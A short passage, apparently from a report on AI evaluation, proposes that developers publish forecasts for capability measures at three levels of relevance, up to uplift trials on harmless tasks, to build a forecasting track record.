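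Developers could forecast quantities closer to the decision. Under the ASME standard, a team might define three levels of relevance for the quantities of interest: (a) a general benchmark, (b) tests of the separate steps of the dangerous task, and (c) a trial that measures how much the AI model helps people with a harmless task of similar difficulty. Most published forecasts are at level (a). A developer that already runs trials like those in level (c) could publish a forecast before each one, and would gradually build a record of forecasts on a question much closer to the one it has to answer.
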